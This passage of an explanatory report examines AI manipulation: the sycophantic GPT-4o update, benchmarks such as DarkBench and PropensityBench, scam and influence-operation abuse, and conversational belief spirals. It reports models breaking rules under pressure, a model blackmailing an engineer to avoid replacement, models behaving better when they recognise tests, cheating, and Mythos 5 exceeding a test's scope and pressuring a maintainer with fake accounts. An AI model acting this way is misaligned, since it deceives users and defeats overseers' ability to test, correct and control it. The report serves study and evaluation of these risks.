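Six months later, something similar happened in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

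OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, on 2 May, OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

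The company had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

- Automated tests, including tests of the model's behaviour, generally looked good.
- A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it.
- Safety tests that could block a release looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users.
- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem.

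None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. The company put the good results ahead of its testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The trial with users was a particularly weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the reward. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in a test of approval. The safety tests were weak for a different reason: they treated harm mainly as misuse, and no malicious user is involved when a model flatters a well-meaning one.

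The episode fits the simulations well, but it was not a controlled experiment because several changes happened at once. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Sycophancy is not always manipulation, though a model that feeds someone's anger to earn a good rating comes close. The effect of such a model on its users depends partly on who they are.

### What DarkBench measures

A standard test for manipulation could in principle warn a developer before release. In March 2025, a month before the GPT-4o update, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, published a test for dark patterns, the design tricks that steer users against their own intentions. They wrote example prompts designed to draw out six such patterns, used language models to generate more, and ended up with 660. They gave each prompt once to 14 models, and three of those models also judged the replies.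 The table shows how often each pattern appeared:

| Pattern | What the judges looked for | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | A changed meaning in a summary or rewording | 79% |
| User retention | Attempts to make friends with the user, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Willingness to produce harmful content | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Suggestions that the chatbot is a person | 35% |
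| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Even slight dishonesty that reinforces the user's views | 13% |

The average was 48%, and models ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Models from the same developer tended to have similar scores, which suggests that a company's training choices affect the result.

The prompts were adversarial, so the average measures how often a model produces a dark pattern when someone tries to elicit one. It does not mean that these models manipulated people in half of their conversations. Some categories also fit manipulation poorly. Harmful generation is mostly about misuse. The category with the highest score covers summaries that change the meaning of a text, which may be merely inaccurate. The five patterns other than harmful generation still average about 47%.

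The judges may not have been neutral either. When scoring brand bias, the Gemini judge was more lenient towards Gemini models than the OpenAI and Anthropic judges were. Kran and colleagues also tested models without the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots. The researchers did not test for nagging or attempts to shame customers into staying, which may be more common in models built to sell subscriptions.

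It is unclear whether DarkBench would have detected the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update. It measures sycophancy directly, so OpenAI could have compared the update's score with the previous version's. But Williams and colleagues had already shown that a model can become much more manipulative while its scores on public sycophancy tests barely change.

### What PropensityBench measures

PropensityBench tests whether a model keeps to the rules when breaking them would get the job done. Each of its 979 scenarios gives the model a role, a task and two tools that would both complete the task. One tool is safe and the other is harmful, and the instructions explicitly forbid the harmful one. PropensityBench runs each scenario with six kinds of pressure, such as a tight deadline, financial losses or a threat to replace the model, for a total of 5,874 tests.

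The safe tool always fails. The model learns that the error isn't its fault, and it can keep trying or give up. Meanwhile it receives up to twelve increasingly urgent messages, at first from automated systems and later from senior executives. The test ends when the model uses the harmful tool or the messages run out. If it uses the harmful tool even once, the whole scenario counts against it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, at 79%. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models about the harmful tools, the models called them unsafe more than 99% of the time on average, yet many used them under pressure. Asking a model whether manipulation is wrong therefore cannot establish that it will not manipulate people. The researchers also found that a model's general ability had little to do with its score.

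Because a model can complete its task in this test only by breaking the rules, a score of 79% does not mean that it would misbehave in 79% of ordinary jobs. The test still shows what a model does when the honest way of doing a job stops working, a situation familiar to salespeople. Someone could adapt it to manipulation by giving a sales model an honest script that never closes a sale and a dishonest one that does, then having a manager demand results.

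### Results from 2026

DarkBench and PropensityBench both tested models that companies have since replaced. More recent evidence comes mainly from the system cards that developers publish with new models. Anthropic found, for example, that in conversations about disordered eating, Claude Mythos 5.1 presented itself as a confidant less than earlier models did. This result describes the model's propensity in that setting and does not show how it would behave as a sales agent.

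Anthropic's November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 raised a problem for all such results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the card's measure of how often the model's belief that it was in a test influenced what it did. Investigators inspected the model's internal activity in each test conversation, and another model scored the evidence from 1 to 10. In 43% of conversations, the score was 6 or higher, meaning the investigators could connect the belief to a concrete choice. That share was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

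### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, tests will understate its propensity to manipulate. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that leading models can reliably tell tests from real use, and that some reason about how to respond strategically. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving system are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

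Telling a model that its task is part of a benchmark can greatly change how often it cheats. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. When one added line said that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work, which peralice calls very tentative, covers only one task and concerns cheating, not manipulation.

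cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 was aware of a test but says almost nothing about how this changed its behaviour. This is a fair criticism. A model that recognises every test and behaves the same way regardless is much less worrying than one that recognises a few and hides its habits in those. Testers can measure the difference by running the same conversation with and without signs that it is a test, as peralice did.

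Testers can also make the signs of a test harder for a model to spot. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment environments for this purpose. Realistic tests should be easier to build for manipulation by a chatbot than for an agent with access to a whole computer network, since the chatbot sees only instructions and a customer's messages. Using real customers' questions, with their consent, would help.

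Models can also behave worse when they suspect they are being tested. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network but left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and that these affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the challenge and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that the people affected are simulated, which seems right given that the model affected real people in July.

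### A model that manipulates for its own ends

So far the model has manipulated people to please them, or because its instructions or rewards pointed that way. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, analyse a different danger, in which a model has acquired a goal that its developer did not intend and manipulates the developer's staff to pursue it. They make three claims about such a model:

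- It would be likely to try, because people control access to systems and are often the weakest part of a company's security.
- It would be likely to succeed unless the company prepared for it, because many employees work with the model and some would trust it.
- The result could be catastrophic if employees helped the model to escape oversight, or if the company's attitude to safety slowly changed.

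This is an analysis of what could happen, and the evidence for its three claims differs in strength. For the first claim, it cites tests in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of simulated scenarios where it faced replacement. That rate is high, but the condition is very specific. Blackmail is also coercion, so the result is better evidence that the model will pressure people than that it tends to manipulate them, although Dassanayake and colleagues define manipulation more broadly to include threats and bribes.

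In the UK AISI incident, a model put pressure on an outsider without being instructed to. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that, in the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted. The model seems to have been trying to complete the challenge it had been set, not pursuing a secret aim of its own, so the incident does not confirm the whole analysis. But it does suggest that a model can deceive someone who stands in its way without having strange goals.

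Dassanayake and colleagues describe three ways for a company to argue that a model is safe to use internally. It can show that the model is unable to manipulate staff, that other controls would stop an attempt, or that the model would not try. In 2025, they thought the first argument would still work, because systems at the time probably could not carry out advanced attacks. That argument is weaker now that models are more persuasive than expert humans in written conversation, though persuading a stranger about public policy is easier than getting a security engineer to break the rules.

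The third argument is about propensity, and they consider current methods of supporting it largely insufficient. Good behaviour in a test designed to tempt the model is weak evidence if the model may have recognised the test. This is a problem for the evidence on propensity that Anthropic's voluntary policy recommends. A company would need to combine tests with controls that work even if the tests are wrong, such as requiring a second person to approve sensitive access.

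### Tactics that nobody intended

A propensity test measures how often a model behaves a certain way under given conditions, and it can do so without settling whether the behavior is manipulation. One could argue that a learned habit is not, because neither the company nor the model intends it. But a developer who finds that its model states false deadlines in 3% of sales conversations has a problem to fix even if the habit isn't manipulation.

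Knowing whether a model plans would still help predict what it does when the developer blocks one tactic, but planning is hard to infer from a change of tactics. In the booking experiment, the model moved from lying to subtle discouragement once the filter removed the lies. Planning could explain the change, but further training could also have produced it without planning, by rewarding replies that got past the filter and still pleased users.

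The model's written reasoning does not settle the matter. When Williams and colleagues had the therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's good. Sometimes it openly considered deceiving users for their benefit. The researchers think training had shaped the reasoning towards whatever earned rewards, and they warn that such text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. In later work, Järviniemi and colleagues similarly found that Mythos 5 and models from other companies gave invalid justifications for harmful actions. Mythos 5 often took these actions in situations where, when asked directly, it said real people would be hurt.

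### Low rates and large numbers

A tendency to manipulate that is too rare to show up in tests can still matter when a model has many users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update. If each had one conversation a week and the model manipulated the user in one conversation out of 10,000, it would manipulate 50,000 people every week.

Tests can easily miss manipulation that occurs in only one in 10,000 conversations. A tester who runs 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing none. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 conversations with no manipulation, all under conditions that resemble real use.

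A chatbot that manipulates many people may still be no worse than the alternative. Human salespeople probably manipulate far more than one customer in 10,000, so a chatbot that replaced them could reduce the total. This is less reassuring if the chatbot manipulates the same people each time. If 2% of ChatGPT's users at the time were as susceptible as those in the therapy experiment, that would have been ten million people, and an average over all users would hide what happened to them. Developers should therefore report rates for vulnerable users separately.

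### What the developer has to change

If manipulation is a propensity, the developer is mainly responsible, because it chooses the rewards and can retrain the model. A company that buys access to a model can change the model's instructions but usually not its tendencies, and users can do even less. But a company that trains the model further on its own sales or engagement figures becomes responsible for what the model learns from that training.

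Training is the first remedy, but the simulations show that adding safety examples while keeping a bad reward is not enough. The developer has to change the reward itself, for example by giving users' approval less weight or having someone other than the user judge whether a reply was honest. The developer also has to look for new tactics after each fix, since the model may replace an obvious lie with subtler pressure.

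Rewarding long-term satisfaction may or may not reduce manipulation. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, which makes sense if people eventually regret listening to flattery. But Williams and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that manipulation gets worse when a system optimises for effects further in the future, because it has time to change what people want. When they trained models to optimise over up to ten steps, the models did not become notably more harmful, but the training was too unstable to settle the question. A user's satisfaction after six months could also reflect dependence on the chatbot rather than good advice.

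The developer also has to test for the tendency where it is most likely to appear. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training, which usually only the company that trained the model can do. The results must then be able to stop a release. After April 2025, OpenAI committed to blocking a launch over problems of behaviour and personality, even if the user trials looked good.

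Changing a model's instructions can reduce a problem while developers prepare a fuller fix. Late on a Sunday, OpenAI first responded to GPT-4o's sycophancy by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT adds to every conversation. OpenAI reported that this quickly removed much of the negative effect, whereas the return to the older model began on Monday and took about a day. But new instructions don't remove the learned tendency, which may reappear when another company uses the same model with its own instructions.

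## Manipulation as misuse

If manipulation is misuse, the fault lies in somebody's harmful purpose, and the first remedy is to stop that person. This view makes sense for criminals and propagandists but works less well when the manipulator is a company with an ordinary commercial aim.

### Three actors

Three kinds of people or organisations might misuse a model to manipulate:

- an outside abuser, who uses a general-purpose model for fraud or a covert influence campaign;
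- a business customer, who builds a manipulative product on another company's model;
- a company that tunes its own chatbot to keep people talking.

The clearest case of misuse is someone outside the developer, such as a fraudster, who uses its AI to manipulate a victim. The fraudster gains only if the victim loses, so the harm is intentional. He also breaks the developer's rules, and the developer can close his account.

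Misuse by a business customer can be harder to judge. Suppose a subscription service tells its chatbot to remind departing customers what they will lose. That could produce an honest list of features or a guilt trip. One test is whether the service would still make its money if customers understood what the chatbot was doing. If it wouldn't, misuse seems a fair description. Some cases are easy, such as the business customer described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), a fraudster whose software used OpenAI's models in a romance scam.

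A company that tunes its own product may have no harmful aim. It may just want people to come back, as a good language tutor does. Suppose it rewards its chatbot for long conversations, and the chatbot learns to make users feel guilty for leaving, as some companion apps do. As with the sales-trained chatbot, this becomes misuse once the managers notice the guilt trips and keep them for the revenue. The usual remedy of enforcing the company's rules is then gone, because the company would have to enforce them against itself. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update was a more innocent case, since the company did not want the flattery and withdrew the update.

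### What scammers use models for

OpenAI has published reports on abuse of its models for more than two years. These reports are good evidence of what abusers do, but they cover only the people OpenAI caught.

OpenAI divides a typical scam into three stages: making contact, stirring up emotion and taking the money. The romance scam, which very likely operated from Cambodia, used models at each of them:

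1. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist.
2. The conversation moved to Telegram, where human workers and automated replies built up trust. A "mentor" then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the victim to complete paid "tasks".
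3. The payments grew until the scammers invented a last large fee, collected it and blocked the victim.

The scammers' own messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either claim. Another group posed as law firms that recover money for fraud victims, and took more money from those victims. It mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages and make replies sound like a lawyer's.

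These scams count as manipulation under any of the philosophical accounts. But the scammers often used the model for tasks that would be harmless elsewhere, such as translating a message or keeping a list of customers.

### How far influence campaigns reached

OpenAI rates covert campaigns on the Brookings Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (activity that stays on one platform) to 6. The campaigns in the table come from the February report and three later ones: *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, which appeared in October.

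| Campaign | Main use of ChatGPT | Reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina | Articles and batches of comments | Pages with a few hundred followers; some regional news sites | Low 4 |
| Pro-Russian articles in Africa under an apparently invented academic's name | Long articles and social media posts | One page with about 3,000 followers; several news sites | Low 4 |
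| Content for Rybar, a Russian network | Translations and batches of comments | Main Telegram channel with 1.4 million subscribers | High 3 |
| Two Chinese campaigns on data centres and tariffs | Short comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| A fake Russian think tank, the International Burke Institute | Promotional posts | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
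| A Russian front organisation in Latin America | Internal reports | False claims that prompted official denials | 5 |

The last campaign is the most serious. It was the first level 5 campaign that OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators had ChatGPT create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. They also recruited local researchers, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

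The same October report covers an Iranian campaign that invented seven journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 of their articles, in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The campaign's social media comments attracted very little attention.

AI writing does not seem to have determined how many people saw a message. A user linked to Rybar generated seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The tweet with the most views had more than 150,000 and was posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, while the one with the fewest had 57 and was posted by an account with 827 followers.

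Views and followers don't show that anybody changed their mind, and OpenAI did not measure beliefs. Most of these campaigns also made little use of the model's ability to change someone's mind in a conversation, which the persuasion experiments tested. They used the model to translate, write copy and do clerical work. OpenAI says the October campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The scammers came closer to the experiments, because they talked to their victims one at a time.

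### How OpenAI found them

Several operators gave themselves away by using ChatGPT for office work. The Russians in Latin America mainly used it to write reports to an unknown superior. Some of the Cambodian scam workers gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had the model edit progress reports on what he called "cyber special operations", which revealed a programme with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

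The African investigation began with a lead from Meta, which removed the Facebook pages. OpenAI discovered the think tank while investigating AI-generated posts that promoted its website. Little of the site's content came from OpenAI's models. Investigators checked 36 of its articles and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere.

### Do models agree to help?

An abuser gets nothing from a model that refuses. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, therefore built the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which tests whether a model will try to persuade someone of a given claim, whatever the result. It has 600 topics in six groups of 100:

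- harmless facts;
- harmless opinions;
- controversial issues;
- conspiracy theories;
- arguments for undermining human control of AI;
- plainly harmful acts, such as torture and human trafficking.

The tested model is instructed to persuade someone of a claim. GPT-4o plays that person, who starts out rejecting the claim, and the two talk for three rounds. GPT-4o also judges whether each message attempts to persuade, while a smaller model checks for refusals. GPT-4o's judgments matched human labels 84% of the time.

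Every model that Kowal and colleagues tested argued for the harmless claims. On the plainly harmful topics, GPT-4o tried to persuade another person to commit a crime in 59 of 100 cases. Yet it refused every time the researchers asked it for direct help with the same acts.

In February 2026 the group published results for newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*:

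| Model | Attempts on plainly harmful topics |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30–35% |
| Claude Opus 4 | About 30% |
| GPT-5.1 | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Near zero |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | About 25% |

All three companies have since released newer models, so these figures do not describe what people use today. They do show that refusal can change a lot between versions, and that newer versions sometimes refuse less. Kowal and colleagues note that Google's own safety report also found Gemini 3 Pro more inclined to manipulate than earlier models.

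Like most persuasion tests, this one does not separate manipulation from fair persuasion. The distinction hardly matters for plainly harmful topics, since there is no acceptable way to talk someone into torture, but it matters more for controversial issues, where a model that argues one side on request may just be helping a student prepare for a debate.

### What models do once they have agreed

PersuSafety also measures the tactics used. In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o1 to draft persuasion tasks, and human reviewers removed the implausible ones, leaving 472 unethical tasks, such as financial scams, and 100 ethically neutral ones. Each of eight models then tried to persuade a simulated person in a conversation of up to 15 turns. Human checkers recorded refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the use of 15 unethical tactics from 0 (absent) to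 2 (clearly present), and human reviewers found its scores 92.6% accurate.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the unethical tasks, while Mistral-7B, a small open model, accepted most of them. But when Claude took part, it used unethical tactics more than the other models did. Deception and manipulative emotional appeals were the most common tactics for most models.

Two problems weaken the comparison between models. The researchers scored tactics only in the tasks a model had accepted, so Claude's average comes from a smaller and possibly unusual set, and Claude was scoring itself. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a high refusal rate as proof that a model uses ethical tactics in the tasks it accepts.

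The neutral tasks are more revealing because nobody in them has a harmful aim, so any manipulation should be classed as a propensity. When the researchers told Claude about the other person's weaknesses, its score for manipulative emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77 and its score for guilt-tripping rose from 0.70 to 1.28. A charity or a gym could get the same behavior from Claude without wanting to manipulate anyone.

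### Refusal is a trained tendency

Misuse and propensity overlap even when a user sets out to manipulate someone. The user supplies the purpose, but training largely determines whether the model complies, so a refusal rate also measures the model's propensity to comply. GPT-4o's results suggest that its training covered requests for help committing a crime much better than requests for help persuading someone else to commit one.

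Developers can close such gaps. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that new versions of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models made far fewer attempts after FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the Attempt to Persuade Eval, showed the three companies its first results. Google's later reversal suggests that developers need to repeat the test with each release. A company whose model argues for mass murder on request shares the blame with the person who asked.

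A model's refusal doesn't always stop a campaign, though. In October 2025 the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister, and the model refused. About two weeks later he asked it to polish a progress report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. It achieved little. The posts that OpenAI found had almost no engagement, and by the operators' own count the platforms removed nearly 200 of their accounts within days. Platform enforcement probably did more to stop this campaign than the refusal did.

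### Is monitoring better than testing?

When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it said that many of the challenges needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Most large-scale harm comes from people who run campaigns, and a campaign becomes visible only when they use the model.
2. Tests before release cannot reproduce those campaigns well.
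3. Much of the harm depends on things outside the model, such as fake accounts and careless news sites.
4. Monitoring and society-wide measures will therefore prevent more harm than testing the model.

The threat reports support the first and third steps. No laboratory test would have found the Latin American front organisation, and the six tweets suggest that followers mattered more than wording.

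Critics objected mostly to the conclusion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz points to the highest persuasion level in the framework's first version, which covered models that could get almost anyone to act against their own interest. He argues that no society-wide measure could cope with such a model. People under its influence might not want to stop it, so the harm could be permanent even if it built up slowly. He accepts that harms that society can repair after they start may not belong in the framework, but he objects to OpenAI's assumption that persuasion will remain one of them.

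Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected other reactions in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, a report for Fortune. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules, and said it remained to be seen how this would work in politics. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, was much more critical. She said the decision ignored context, since persuasion might be far more dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, or under an authoritarian government. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive.

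The best reply came from a safety researcher at another organisation, who told Fortune anonymously that he considered it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service. He said the risk is hard to evaluate before release, and is vaguer and more ambivalent than the risk of a biological attack. The last point is strong because persuasive writing has many innocent uses.

But the difficulty of testing depends on what the tester wants to know. Measuring how a model changes real people's beliefs takes months, while the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which can test whether a model will argue for terrorism, took about ten minutes for a model that its developer offers online. It exposed a fault that the developer could fix before any abuser found it. So the argument supports monitoring, but it isn't a good reason to give up tests.

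Mowshowitz's worry is harder to assess. The persuasion experiments found no model that comes close to talking almost anyone into anything. But he argues that a company should measure how persuasive its models are before the danger arrives, and that monitoring for abuse does not do this.

### What monitoring cannot see

A developer can monitor only what passes through its own systems. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a private computer, where the developer cannot see how it is used or close the user's account. The Chinese operation used DeepSeek and Qwen in this way. Such models may also comply readily with harmful requests. In Begmuratov's small student project, *Reproducing FAR.AI's study on LLMs*, four open-weight models argued for conspiracy theories in 85% to 100% of cases.

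Abusers also divide their work among several AI models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that this seemed to be growing more common, and that one Russian group had ChatGPT write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. When the models belong to different companies, each developer sees only part of the work, and that part may look innocent.

Much of the harm happens on other platforms. OpenAI matched comments from its logs to posts on X and Telegram, but it could not establish how the Rybar texts had reached the accounts that posted them. In the Latin American campaign, it mostly saw internal reports, not the material that the public saw. The romance scammers moved their victims to Telegram, so OpenAI saw only what the scammers pasted into ChatGPT or sent through their automated system.

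A company can examine private chats on its own service, but reading everyone's conversations closely would be a serious intrusion. Detectors built to spot coordinated campaigns will miss a chatbot that makes a lonely user feel guilty for leaving, and a company that profits from long conversations has little reason to look for this behavior.

### Rules, bans and provenance marks

If manipulation is misuse, responsibility shifts from the developer towards the abuser, or the deployer who builds the manipulative product. The developer still has to train the model to refuse manipulative requests, and must also act on any abuse it finds. The main remedies are usage rules, account enforcement and provenance marking.

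Usage rules work best on business customers, who have a contract and something to lose. A rule against false deadlines gives the developer a reason to cut off a sales company that tells the AI to use them. The rule does little to deter a fraudster, though it makes banning him uncontroversial.

Bans make abuse harder, but they rarely stop it permanently. The Russian, Iranian and Chinese operators used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to reach a service that OpenAI does not offer in Russia or China. The October 2025 report also describes a Russian group that came back after an earlier ban. Enforcement works better when companies share what they find, because one company can remove the pages while another closes the accounts used to write their content.

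Provenance marking attaches a record of origin to content, so that a platform or reader can check whether AI made it. The record doesn't show whether the content is honest. OpenAI sits on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry coalition that develops a standard for provenance marking, and has supported state laws on provenance in Florida and California. The method suits images, audio and video better than text, which anyone can copy without the record. Some operators already removed the long dashes they thought revealed ChatGPT's style. Marks would also have missed the articles the think tank copied and those the Latin American researchers wrote themselves.

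These remedies do little to stop a company from tuning its own chatbot for engagement. The company writes the usage rules, controls the accounts and reads the logs, and its users already know they are talking to an AI. Somebody outside the company, such as a consumer regulator, would have to intervene.

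## Manipulation as an interaction failure

If manipulation is an interaction failure, the harm depends on the particular user, the particular system and the course of their conversation. On this view, the frightened saver lost her money because she was anxious and the chatbot kept agreeing with her. If that is right, a company can't establish that its chatbot is safe by testing the model alone, or by checking whether any customer has a harmful aim. Several randomised trials show that conversations with agreeable chatbots change what people think and want, but there is less evidence that the harm depends on who the user is.

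### Testing a model and testing a conversation

The placement owes much to Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. They worked at Google DeepMind and divided safety evaluation into three layers, which they illustrated with false information:

| Layer | What evaluators study | Question about false information | Who is best placed to test |
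|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model and its parts | How often does the model state falsehoods? | The model's developer |
| Human interaction | People using the system for some purpose | Do users believe them? | The company that builds the application |
| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the environment | Does trust in shared media fall? | Governments and other outside bodies |

The capability layer covers whatever a tester can learn from a model alone, including how often the model flatters people, so it also includes propensity.

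The idea comes from safety engineering. Engineers used to check a hazardous plant part by part and judge the whole plant by the combined results. This works badly where people and software interact freely, because parts that work individually can still fail in combination. Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the existing tests of generative AI in October 2023 and found that most covered only the capability layer.

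*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains why testing single replies misses harms that build up over repeated use. Some harmful behaviour is compositional, meaning that each reply looks harmless but the repetition does damage, as when a chatbot warmly agrees with a user forty times in a row. Other behaviour is emergent and appears only after several turns. A companion chatbot might begin to talk about its feelings on the twentieth message, long after a standard test has ended. The paper adds that most tests are designed around one typical user and record the model's output but not its effect on people. A tester can find a guilt trip in a transcript without learning whether the user gave in to it.

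### The feedback loop

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe how such a conversation can go wrong. They call the process bidirectional belief amplification. In their example, a worker's team has gone to lunch without them:

1. The user voices a belief: the team may have left them out on purpose.
2. The chatbot affirms it, because training on human approval has made agreement likely.
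3. The user takes the reply as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider. Their confidence grows, and so does their reliance on the chatbot, which seems to understand them.
4. The user's next message states the suspicion more firmly and perhaps adds another slight.
5. The chatbot's next reply depends on the whole conversation so far, so it starts from the stronger version.

The user and the chatbot both contribute to an interaction failure. People tend to favour information that fits what they already believe, and chatbots tend to supply it. If a user feels left out of a lunch, a colleague might mention that it was a last-minute idea, but a chatbot has only what the user has typed.

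Dohnány and colleagues tested the loop in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played the user, a second played the chatbot, and a third rated how paranoid each message was. A more paranoid message from the chatbot predicted a more paranoid one from the user (a coefficient of 0.37), and the reverse effect was slightly larger (0.45). However, no people took part, and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. They say many aspects of their proposal are speculative, but two of the researchers are clinicians who have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

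*Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion shared by two people. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that the chatbot is not insane, which makes the comparison "more figurative than accurate". This is a fair objection to the name, but the loop requires only a chatbot that responds to what the user says.

Some evidence now comes from real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) compares two statistical models of what appear to be the same logs. The model in which the user and the chatbot influence each other fits significantly better than the one in which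 the chatbot does not influence the user. So the chatbots probably did more than echo their users. But everyone in the sample had reported harm, so the logs cannot show how often ordinary conversations go this way.

### How common is it?

The best figures on frequency come from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*. They analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025, using Claude models to classify the transcripts so that nobody had to read them. They looked for the potential for what they call disempowerment, which takes three forms:

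- the conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality;
- the user hands moral judgements to the AI;
- the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values, such as what to write to a partner.

Severe cases were rare. The most common form, distorted beliefs, was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases a day. Milder cases were much more common in some areas. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three forms, compared with under 1% of those about software.

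For distorted beliefs, the pattern resembles the loop. Chatbots most often distorted beliefs by agreeing sycophantically with users, and rarely by inventing claims. Users usually asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, and most of these conversations escalated. In some, the chatbot answered claims of surveillance with words such as "CONFIRMED". The other two forms mostly stayed at the same level throughout the conversation. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to write every message to a boyfriend may be relying too heavily on it from the start, without that reliance growing.

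Some users visibly acted on what the AI told them. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some people sent messages the AI had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since most people who regret a message don't return to tell the chatbot.

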